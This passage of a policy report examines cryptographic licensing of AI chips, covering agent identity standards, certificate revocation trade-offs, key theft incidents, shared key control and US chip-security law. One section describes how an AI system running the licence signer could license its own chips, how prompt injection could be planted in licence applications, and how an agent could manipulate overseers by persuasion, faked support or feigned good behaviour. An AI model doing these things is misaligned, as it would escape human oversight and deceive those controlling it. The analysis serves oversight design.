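| DPoP | Ties a token to a key, so that a copied token is useless alone | Available |
| AuthZEN (OpenID Foundation) | Gives programs a common way to ask a policy engine for a decision | Specification available |
| WIMSE (IETF) | Identifies programs that work across several systems | In development |
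| Transaction Tokens | Carry the details of a request along a chain of services and agents | In development |
| Personal Agent Protocol (Meta and Sierra) | Lets a website recognise a customer's agent and give it a session of its own | Draft 0.1, October 2026 |

The OAuth changes are at an early stage. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) describes autumn meetings about whether the standard's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement, and cautions that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard. In November the IETF also held an exploratory session on how to trace delegation between agents.

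NIST is trying to combine these parts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible project in February, and more than 600 responses followed. Companies largely agreed in their responses to a related NIST consultation. Firms including Okta and Cloudflare asked for unique credentials for each agent, limited authority, and the ability to withdraw that authority at machine speed, and they regarded NIST's existing identity guidelines as an incomplete foundation for agents (Technology Policy Institute, 2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that agents and their users expect more detailed control than today's identity systems can deliver.

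In October NIST published ten principles for agent identity, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an identity that people can trace to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should not depend on what it decides to try. It should be unable to alter the record of its actions, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. NIST accepts that current standards don't satisfy every principle.

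The next step is to test commercial products against these ideas. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September NIST's cybersecurity centre outlined a demonstration with agents that help to develop and run software. The centre plans to finish with a practical guide that includes working examples. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still asking for comments in November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since a September executive order.)

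Systems for establishing identity are much more developed than those for authorising actions. In November Eichholtzer assessed how well existing government systems could deal with agents, and found them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action but only partly able to establish whom an agent acts for. Eichholtzer described the means of confirming that an action is within the agent's authority as still "to be built". These standards also apply only to software, and none defines a licence for an AI chip.

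### If an AI system ran the signer

Fixed rules will sometimes block a hospital that has just moved its servers or let through a smuggler whose paperwork is in order. A regulator might therefore be tempted to have an AI system judge the requests, since it could read supporting documents and notice odd patterns in far more cases than people could.

But a chip lock restrains an AI system only because the system depends on someone else for permission. If the system also ran the signer, it could license the chips it was running on. In his original proposal, Aguirre assumed that an AI system that escaped control would have to seize the source of the keys, but in this case its operators would already have given it that source.

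This could go wrong even if the AI system had no goal of escaping. It would read licence applications, and an applicant could plant instructions in the box marked "purpose of computation". NIST's principles call for deterministic decisions about access, but a language model doesn't reliably give the same answer to the same request under the same rules.

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published advice for organisations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the advice is to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". These could include a misconfigured signer, which would be unusually valuable for an agent to find.

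Leaving the slow decisions to people would not remove all the risk. Chandra and colleagues point out that an agent could influence the people who vote on its budget by persuading them, faking public support, or behaving well until it had a good reputation. They call this the central open problem of their design. The problem would be worse if the voters relied on the same AI system for information about the signer's performance.

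A safer arrangement would let the AI system recommend decisions but not sign them. A simple program would sign only recommendations within fixed limits, and people would control both the program and the limits. A separate signer, with a different key, would license the AI system's own chips. The AI system could not then raise the total amount of computing or extend its own running time. It could still recommend licensing the wrong 10,000 chips out of a million, and the program would sign their licences because the total was within the limit.

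## How would a key or licence be withdrawn once it is in use?

A signer that licenses the wrong 10,000 chips cannot undo the signatures, which stay mathematically valid for ever. The enforcement point therefore needs some other reason to reject those licences. The authoriser can publish a list of cancelled keys and licences, confirm whether a licence is still valid each time someone uses it, or issue short-lived licences and stop renewing them. Browsers and websites have tried all three methods with certificates, and most of the evidence on how revocation works at scale comes from them.

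### Lists, live checks and expiry

A revocation list is a signed file containing the serial numbers of cancelled certificates. A browser downloads it and looks up the certificate a website has sent. The list goes out of date between editions. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) cites a list that Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates, published on 22 April 2026 and planned to replace on 1 May. A browser that relied on its copy could have accepted a cancelled certificate for up to nine days.

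In a live check, the browser queries the issuer about whether a single certificate has been revoked. The issuer has to answer every user at any hour, and it learns who is visiting which site. At the start of 2025, Let's Encrypt was receiving 340 billion of these queries a month, or about 140,000 a second. The answers can still be out of date, because issuers generally take them from the current list of revoked certificates and browsers can reuse them for days.

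Expiry needs no message at all. APNIC quotes Adam Langley, a Google engineer: "If you want to 'revoke' a certificate, just stop renewing it."

The methods differ most when the enforcement point can't reach the authoriser. A check "fails open" if it then accepts the permission, and "fails closed" if it rejects it.

| Method | What happens when the network fails | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
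| Revocation list | The old list stays in use, so newly cancelled keys still work | People whom a cancelled key could harm |
| Live check, failing open | Every permission works, cancelled or not | The same people |
| Live check, failing closed | Every permission stops working at once | Honest users |
| Expiry | Permissions work until they run out, then all stop | Potential victims at first, honest users later |

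Most browsers fail open, meaning they accept a certificate when they cannot check whether it has been revoked. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. When they made revocation information unavailable, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted the website's certificate. No mobile browser checked for revocation at all. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) still describes failing open as the usual behaviour.

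Browser makers had a good reason for this. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) cites a three-month study in which only 86.1% of the servers that distribute revocation lists were available. Another study, cited in *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021), concluded that the servers for live checks were too unreliable for browsers to require an answer. A browser that failed closed would have seemed broken to its users, who would have switched to another. But failing open defeats much of the purpose of checking, because an attacker who can intercept a user's traffic can usually block the query too.

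Newer designs send the list to the enforcement point in advance. *Atlas* (2026) distributes compressed lists to the gateways that internet-connected devices use. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) proposes sending ranges of cancelled serial numbers to every machine in the core of a mobile phone network, so that each can check a certificate without contacting another system.

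These designs work when whoever runs the enforcement point wants the update. A bank would want its own gateway to stop accepting a hijacked agent's permissions. But the owner of a smuggled chip would block the revocation list, just as they would block a remote "off" command, so expiry is the only method left for chips in hostile hands.

### What a shorter permission costs

Suppose there are N processes, each taking r actions a second, and each permission lasts T seconds. Every process needs a new permission every T seconds, so the authoriser must issue

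N / T permissions a second.

The worst moment to decide to stop a process is just after renewing its permission. The process can then continue for another T seconds and take up to

r × T further actions.

If the decision came at a random moment, the average would be half that. Multiplying the two quantities gives

(N / T) × (r × T) = N × r.

T has cancelled out. The product is simply the number of actions that all the processes together take each second, and the authoriser can't change it by choosing a different T. Halving the lifetime of a permission halves the number of actions after a decision to stop, but doubles the number of permissions to issue. For a million agents taking ten actions a second, the product is always 10 million:

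| Each permission lasts | Permissions issued per second | Most actions one agent can take after the decision to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 | 864,000 |
| 1 hour | 278 | 36,000 |
| 1 minute | 16,667 | 600 |
| 0.1 seconds (one action) | 10 million | 1 |

The last row amounts to a live check on every action. If each RSA signature takes 5 milliseconds, one processor could easily issue the day-long permissions. The one-minute permissions would need 83 processors, and a permission for every action would need 50,000. Using message authentication codes instead of signatures would reduce the 50,000 to about 200, but every gateway would then hold a secret key that someone could steal.

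Shorter permissions also make the agents more dependent on the network. If day-long permissions expire evenly throughout the day, and agents renew only at the last moment, a one-hour network failure stops about 4% of them. With one-minute permissions, the same failure stops all of them within the first minute.

A list can reduce the signing work. If each gateway rejects everything once its list is more than a minute old, a cancelled agent can still take only about 600 more actions, but the authoriser signs one list a minute instead of a million permissions. It must still deliver the list to every gateway each minute, and a network failure stops the agents just as quickly.

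The only way to improve both quantities is to check fewer actions. If one action in 1,000 is a payment or another action that is hard to reverse, the gateway could check those actions live and rely on day-long permissions for the rest. The authoriser would answer 10,000 queries a second instead of 10 million. After the decision to stop an agent, it could make no more payments, instead of up to 864. However, someone has to decide in advance which actions are minor, and a mailbox search might look minor until the agent found a password there.

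### Why websites are moving to shorter certificates

Liu and colleagues found that issuers had revoked more than 8% of the certificates in their sample, yet the list that Google sent to its Chrome browser covered only 0.35% of all revocations. Often, nobody requests a revocation. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined 52.2 million certificates for newly registered web addresses and found 675,000 that were still valid after the address's registration ended. The former owner could still have a valid certificate for an address that somebody else might buy. Issuers revoked only 4% of these certificates, and half of the 675,000 remained valid for at least 75 days after the registration ended.

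When issuers did revoke a certificate, they typically cut the remaining risk period by 92%. That figure comes from the issuers' records, so it doesn't show whether browsers detected the revocation. New addresses are more likely than old ones to lapse quickly, which makes the problem look more common than it is on the web as a whole.

The study also compared certificates with systems that use other methods. Maven Central, a large library of software components, checks that a publisher owns its web address when the publisher first registers, and never withdraws permission automatically. About 15% of its publishers' accounts were linked to addresses that had expired. One version of a naming service for cryptocurrency accounts checks ownership at every use, so an outdated link normally lasts only a few minutes.

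In April 2025 the web industry voted to rely more on expiry by shortening the lifetimes of certificates. Twenty-five certificate issuers and all four browser makers voted in favour, five issuers abstained, and nobody voted against (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). The proposal argued that revocation depends on several parties acting in time, and that issuers don't always revoke certificates by the required deadline. It described expiry dates and their enforcement as "incredibly reliable".

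The table combines the industry's limits, from Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, with the plans in Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

| From | Longest permitted lifetime | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
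| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Website owners who want a shorter certificate lifetime can already choose six days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* make the address of a revocation list optional in certificates this short-lived.

APNIC doubts that the change will improve security much, since attackers now finish their work in minutes or hours. The formula supports this objection. An AI agent taking ten actions a second could take 38.9 million of them in 45 days, so that lifetime would be far too long for it. The timetable suggests that a large industry prefers expiry to revocation, but it is weaker evidence that 45 days is short enough.

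The main obstacle to shorter lifetimes is the risk that renewal will fail. Encryption Consulting, a firm that advises companies on certificates, cites a survey in which 45% of organisations had suffered certificate-related downtime in the past year. It also reports that Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours on 8 May 2026. Let's Encrypt advises websites to renew when two-thirds of a certificate's lifetime has passed. A site following that advice with a 90-day certificate would have had 30 days left to renew, whereas an agent renewing a one-minute permission at the same point in its lifetime would have had 20 seconds.

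### DigiNotar, 2011

A revocation list can include only certificates that the issuer knows about. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government, lost track of its own after an intruder reached its signing servers on 1 July 2011. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the report of the official investigation, dates the first false certificates to 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared certificates with the company's records. It revoked the false certificates it could find but missed one for google.com.

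An attacker used that certificate to intercept traffic between Google and about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. On 28 August a user posted a warning that Chrome had displayed. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, after it had been usable for 50 days.

Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same servers. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server that answered live checks so that it approved only certificates DigiNotar knew to be genuine, rather than any certificate that was not on the cancelled list. This covered any false certificates that Fox-IT had not identified, but only for browsers that made the live check.

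Two days later the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, as did most browser makers that had not already done so. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Honest customers had to replace their certificates too, and the authorities did not revoke the government's certificates until 28 September. They exempted certificates used by the tax administration from the last round of revocations in November, because revoking them would have disrupted its work and it had taken other precautions. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* calls the general problem "too big to be revoked". The sole authoriser for a million chips would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

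DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, but the intruder did not need to copy the keys to use them. Once staff had activated them with smartcards, anyone who controlled the servers could use them. The keys must have been active on some servers during the intrusion, because the software was automatically signing new revocation lists with them.

### Microsoft, 2023

Short-lived permissions offer little protection if a thief can sign new ones. In 2023 hackers linked to China forged access tokens for Microsoft's email service, using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. That year it stopped replacing keys of this type after replacing them by hand contributed to a major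 outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

The key remained usable until 24 June 2023, about seven years after its creation and 27 months after its planned retirement. The hackers had used it for at least 40 days, since 15 May or earlier. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a software flaw let it open organisations' accounts too. The hackers reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

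The State Department noticed unusual activity on 15 June in a detailed log that came only with a more expensive subscription. It told Microsoft the next day, and Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. By 27 June, Microsoft had also cleared stored copies of credentials made with the key. It investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, but when the Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed the intrusion, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

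Microsoft had faced the lifetime trade-off one level up, with signing keys instead of permissions. Frequently replacing a key limits how long a thief can use it, but each replacement can interrupt the service. After the outage, Microsoft avoided these interruptions by not replacing the key, so the old one stayed valid.

### If someone steals the licensing key

Someone who stole the key for Petrie's embedded off-switch could license every chip that relied on it, and recovery would be much harder than in the DigiNotar or Microsoft cases. Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar by changing their software, and Microsoft ran the servers that checked its tokens, but the chips would be in their owners' hands, with the public key wired permanently into the circuit.

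A manufacturer could add a spare key with the power to cancel the main one if it were stolen. But owners using forged licences would block the cancellation order, so it would reach only honest owners' chips. Expiry dates wouldn't help either, because the thief could renew the forged licences indefinitely.

Prevention is therefore far more important than revocation for this key. Besides quorum signing, Petrie's proposal to give each batch of chips its own key would limit the damage from a theft, but only if the batches were small. If a manufacturer divided 10 million chips into 100 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 chips, which is still enough to train a frontier model. With 1,000 batches, it would unlock 10,000, the smallest number whose unauthorised use Petrie's design is meant to prevent. The authoriser would also have to store the keys separately. DigiNotar divided its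 work among eight signing servers, and the intruder compromised all of them.

### If someone destroys it

Separate keys for each batch would help here too, since destroying one key would permanently disable only the batch that uses it. The distant backups that Petrie recommends reduce the risk of such a loss but increase the risk of theft.

Suppose each backup site independently has a 1% chance each year of losing its copy and a 1% chance of having it stolen. Using three sites instead of one cuts the chance of losing every copy in the same year from 1% to one in a million, but raises the chance of at least one theft to about 3%. Encrypting the backups makes a stolen copy less useful, but the authoriser must then protect and back up the decryption key.

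Petrie favours licences that last for days because restoring a backup or repairing a broken connection takes time. If owners renewed seven-day licences after two-thirds of their life, every chip would have at least 56 hours in reserve. But a chip that lost power would lose its reserve and couldn't restart until the authoriser was working again.

Petrie's estimate of licence volumes is based on two licences a day, which would leave only a few hours in reserve if each one lasted half a day. Chips could instead start with several days' allowance and top it up twice a day. They would then keep working through a longer outage, but if the authoriser decided to stop an owner, that owner's chips would also have several days of computing left.

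## Who would control the master keys, and what does the law now require?

The rightful holder of a root key could misuse it, even if nobody stole or destroyed it. Whoever licensed most of the world's AI chips could bankrupt a company, or halt a country's AI research, by withholding licences for a few days. The key could belong to the chipmaker, a national regulator or an organisation of states. Or several bodies could each hold a key and have to sign together.

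### One key with one holder

The chipmaker would be the easiest choice, because manufacturers already sign their chips' firmware and have the staff and equipment to guard a valuable key. But a chipmaker could use the key for its own purposes, such as pressuring a customer in a price dispute. It must also obey its own government, so a buyer in another country might reasonably treat a key held by Nvidia as if the United States held it.

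A national regulator that held the keys would at least be answerable to courts and a legislature, though not to foreign owners of the chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider making each chip depend on a licence from the government of the country where it operates. No foreign government could then switch the chip off, but they warn that the home government would gain considerable power over individual users and might abuse it. The scheme also would not restrain the government itself, which could license its own military without limit.

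An organisation of states might decide by vote, but if it had only one key, the cryptography would not enforce the result. A dishonest director, or the country that hosted the headquarters, could seize the key and sign without the other members. Giving each member its own key and building the voting rule into the chip would be safer.

The same rule would have to cover firmware. In Petrie's firmware design, five governments might share control of licences while the manufacturer could still sign new firmware with no licence check. Aarne and Petrie's proposal for an international agreement avoids this by requiring the participating states to approve firmware updates as well as rules.

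### Two signatures out of three

Suppose an American regulator, a Chinese regulator and an international agency each have a private key. Under quorum signing, a chip stores the three corresponding public keys and accepts a licence only if at least two of the three bodies have signed it. No single body can license a chip alone or prevent the other two from licensing one.

The three bodies could instead share one private key, in such a way that any two can use it and one alone learns nothing about it. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each body one point on it:

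- the American regulator gets (1, 10)
- the Chinese regulator gets (2, 13)
- the agency gets (3, 16)

Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single point could lie on a line that crosses the axis anywhere. Real schemes do the same with the remainders of enormous numbers, and the best of them let two bodies produce a signature without ever assembling the key in one place. The chip then checks one ordinary signature against one public key, which would suit Petrie's tiny security blocks. But the finished signature usually doesn't reveal which two bodies made it, so they would need a separate record of who approved what.

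If a licence needs k signatures out of n, then k bodies acting together can issue a bad licence, and n − k + 1 bodies can block a good one. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k makes a bad licence harder to issue but a good one easier to block.

Suppose that in any year each body has a 5% chance of signing something it shouldn't, and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to sign or being unable to.

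| Signatures needed | Chance of a bad licence | Chance of a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| One body acting alone | 5% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 14% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 14% |

A two-out-of-three rule is much better than a single body on both counts. But the figures assume that the bodies fail independently, and governments often don't, since two allies might refuse together during a war.

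### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

A public quorum already protects part of the internet. The domain-name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and many of its records have signatures that lead back to a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps this key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteer officers, who come from several countries and are not ICANN staff. Each officer has a physical key to a box containing a smartcard, and staff need at least three of the seven cards to activate the root key.

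The keyholders meet about four times a year, on camera, for a ceremony that follows a written script. The root key signs the working keys for the next three months, and the working keys sign the everyday records. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed one ceremony by several days. The delay did no harm because the existing signatures were still valid for weeks.

ICANN's key ceremonies show that people can guard a root key carefully and in public for years. They are much weaker evidence that rival governments could share one. The officers confirm that ICANN is following its procedure, and they don't have to decide whether a company should be allowed to train an AI model. They also have no reason to refuse, whereas a government might gain a great deal by stopping its competitors' chips.

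### Three signatures a week for every chip

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that industrial AI chips should stop unless they received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military connection. Buterin would prefer to rely on legal liability for the harm AI causes, but if that proved too weak, would want to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

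The signatures would not name any device, so the same three would work on every chip in the world, and the bodies could not stop one company's chips while leaving another's running. Buterin wants this mainly because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. Without this proof, the three bodies could announce a pause and secretly give that week's signatures to a friendly army.

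This would solve the problem of speed. Petrie's embedded off-switch needs 2 billion signatures a day for a million chips, but Buterin's scheme needs three a week for any number of chips. In a common format, those three signatures would take up 192 bytes. Each body could gather its officials for a ceremony like ICANN's, and owners could bring the signatures into a sealed data centre by hand. The chips would not have to send anything out, so the signers would not learn who owned the chips or how much they were computing.

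However, because the signatures in Buterin's scheme would work on every chip, they would also work on stolen and smuggled ones, and a reckless developer could keep training as long as everyone else could. The scheme could therefore pause AI development worldwide, but it can't replace individual licences.

Requiring all three signatures also lets any one of the three bodies shut down everyone's locked chips. A government that controlled one body could halt AI services in every hospital and bank that relied on those chips, or threaten to do so to win concessions on another issue. The threat would be most believable from a country that had few AI chips or plenty of unlocked ones, since it would lose least. Requiring only two signatures would remove this veto, but two bodies could then keep the chips running after the third had found a real danger.

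The post doesn't describe a circuit, and the timing would need care. A signature for all chips can't contain each chip's own nonce, so a chip would need another way to recognise an old signature. If a chip ran for a week on each set of signatures it hadn't seen before, an owner could leave chips in a warehouse for a year, save the 52 sets published in that time, and then run the chips for a year during a pause. A trustworthy clock in every chip would prevent this.

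A 90% cut also requires locks on at least 90% of the world's AI computing power. Even if every manufacturer took part and the total doubled every year, reaching 90% would take about 3.3 years from the first locked chips, and reaching 99% would take 6.6 years. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

Buterin also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. That seems optimistic, since most phones and laptops are online all the time.

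### Rules that states change together

Under a flexHEG agreement, states would sign changes to the rules, such as a new limit on the size of a training run, instead of weekly permission for chips to run. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, sign. If the states disagreed, the chips could carry on under the old rules. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a baseline set of rules as a fallback, as a kind of bill of rights.

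A state could abandon an ordinary treaty overnight, but to escape these rules it would have to build new chips that did not enforce them, which would take time and probably be noticed. This might reassure a country that was falling behind in AI and might otherwise be tempted to use its military strength while it still could.

The states would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie favour open designs that any country's experts can inspect. They note that the NSA has long been suspected of planting subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and that physical defences are harder to check than cryptography. If rival blocs couldn't agree on one design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. In their example, the second processor raises the extra cost from 5% of the chip's price to 10%. Either bloc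 could also stop the chip with a hidden instruction that made its processor give a wrong answer.

The power to withhold a signature is a more serious danger. Suppose one state secretly finds a way to unlock its own chips. The others discover this and propose an update to close the gap, but if the rules require unanimity, that state can refuse to sign and keep its chips unlocked while everyone else remains bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

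They therefore compare it with a weaker arrangement, in which chips would prove that their owners were obeying the rules but would never stop by themselves. If one side cheated, the other could immediately leave the agreement too, so the cheat would gain less of a lead. Aarne and Petrie conclude that this version would probably be more stable. The conclusion is notable because they helped design flexHEG, and it suggests that rivals might cooperate better without a shared mechanism for stopping chips.

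Any agreement also depends on how much each side wants to win. Suppose that keeping the present balance is worth 1 to a country, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing. If breaking the agreement first gives it a 75% chance of winning, its expected gain is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, so it will cheat. But if a race also brings a chance c of a catastrophe worth nothing to anyone, the expected gain falls to

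1.125 × (1 − c),

which is less than 1 once c exceeds about 11%. Aarne and Petrie reach a similar figure of about 10% with their own model, and infer that even a fairly small perceived risk could hold an agreement together. However, the result is very sensitive to the value of winning. A government that valued victory at 3 instead of 1.5 would cheat unless it put the risk above 56%.

### A guarantee or a kill switch?

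Supporters of chip locks see them as a way for countries to make promises that their rivals would not otherwise believe. A government can secretly break a written promise to limit AI training, but it would find it harder to defeat a lock on every chip. A country with no advanced AI industry could also gain a lasting say over how others use the technology if it held one of the keys.

Critics see the same lock as a kill switch under foreign control. They have a point, because whether a lock is a safeguard or a threat depends on whether the owner trusts the authoriser.

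China has already objected to a much milder measure. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied there was one. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's later summary of its position: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued that a built-in off-switch would be a permanent weakness that owners could not control and hackers could exploit.

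The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares mandatory chip security with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption chip for telephones that let the US government decrypt calls. Two government agencies each held half of each chip's key, so decryption required a quorum, but both agencies belonged to the same government. Splitting the key did little to reassure the public, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

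In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip that let users keep its encryption while locking the government out. The chip used a 16-bit check to confirm that the government could read a call, and a user could defeat it by trying up to 65,536 values. The Center instead describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. For AI chips, Blaze's finding is a warning about owners as well as hackers, since the people most eager to escape a mandatory control may find its flaws first.

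Surveillance is a separate concern that depends on the design. Individual licences would let a regulator monitor who was using computing power, as Aguirre intended. Aarne and Petrie would limit the danger by putting controls only on specialised AI chips, never on personal devices, and by writing protections into national law. They also stress that owners could always see what their chips were reporting and refuse an illegal request. But an owner might not feel free to refuse a government that could withhold the next licence.

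### Finding a chip is different from controlling it

The measures now before the US Congress mostly concern where a chip is. Traders buy restricted AI chips legally in one country, often in Southeast Asia, and send them on to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to detect this. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took.

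Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a signal from a server there would take at least 25 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the network may be busy. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could also leave another machine in Malaysia to reply in its place. Even a perfect check shows only where the chip is, not who is using it over the internet.

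A failed location check doesn't stop the chip either. Aarne and Petrie describe an extra step they call region locking, in which the chip would shut down whenever it could not confirm that it was close enough to an approved server. This would turn the location check into authorisation, because whoever ran the servers could decide which places had working chips. They could not single out individual chips in the same place.

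### What the law required in December 2026

No US law requires a chip to have cryptographic permission before it computes, and the main bill on chip security would not change that.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop a working chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted | Agreed for the annual defence bill, which had not passed | No |
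| Foster's boot lock | Would prevent unlicensed chips from starting | Proposed in 2025, not in the June 2026 text of the Act | Yes |
| Export rule | Requires government permission for more shipments of AI chips | In force since 19 November | No |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Reports the location of chips to Nvidia | Nvidia to require it for some foreign customers | No |

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, came closest to proposing authorisation. In May 2025 he announced plans for a bill under which regulators would require technology to track exported chips and to prevent them from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), which he co-sponsored that month, concentrated on tracking and would have required location verification within 180 days.

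The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that carrying it out would cost the government about $12 million by 2031. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports growing support that month, after allegations that Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China called the allegations unfounded. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final defence package, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for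 half a century, still had to pass the package.

The detailed text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered in June, is probably close to the final one, since Eastland's sources describe only minimal changes to the bills. It would give the commerce secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a landmark server, a regular inspection of the data centre, or a statement from a trustworthy American company that all its chips were accounted for. The secretary could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, where American companies could train their most powerful models as before.

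Under the June text of the Act, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, a lock that depends on location. The clause does not ban either one, although the Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, says that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches.

Within two years, the secretary would also have to study possible improvements, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could later make some of them compulsory. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the first study would be due by the end of 2028, and the secretary would then have up to two more years to impose any requirements based on it. A future secretary who wanted a boot lock would still face a legal argument over whether the Act allowed one. The Act would not change the department's other export powers.

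The export rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences, but these are legal permissions to ship goods. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries, with some exceptions. They also need one to send the chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that rents computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 H100s to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and some other countries. If a foreign data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter must assume that the rule applies.

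US export licensing is authorisation by a national regulator, but it is enforced at the point of sale. The Commerce Department can refuse the next shipment or punish an exporter that lied. It can't withdraw computing power that a data centre already has, because a delivered chip works whether or not its paperwork is valid.

Nvidia has moved closer to what Congress wants. It belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing ("neoclouds") to use its location software, which had been optional until then (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

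TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers and sends measurements to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chip, attestation also confirms that the hardware is genuine. The program already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has not said when it will become mandatory for foreign neoclouds or exactly how audits will check locations. The program only reads data from the chips and can't switch them off. If a smuggler removed it, the chips would disappear from Nvidia's records, which might prompt an inspection, but they would keep running.
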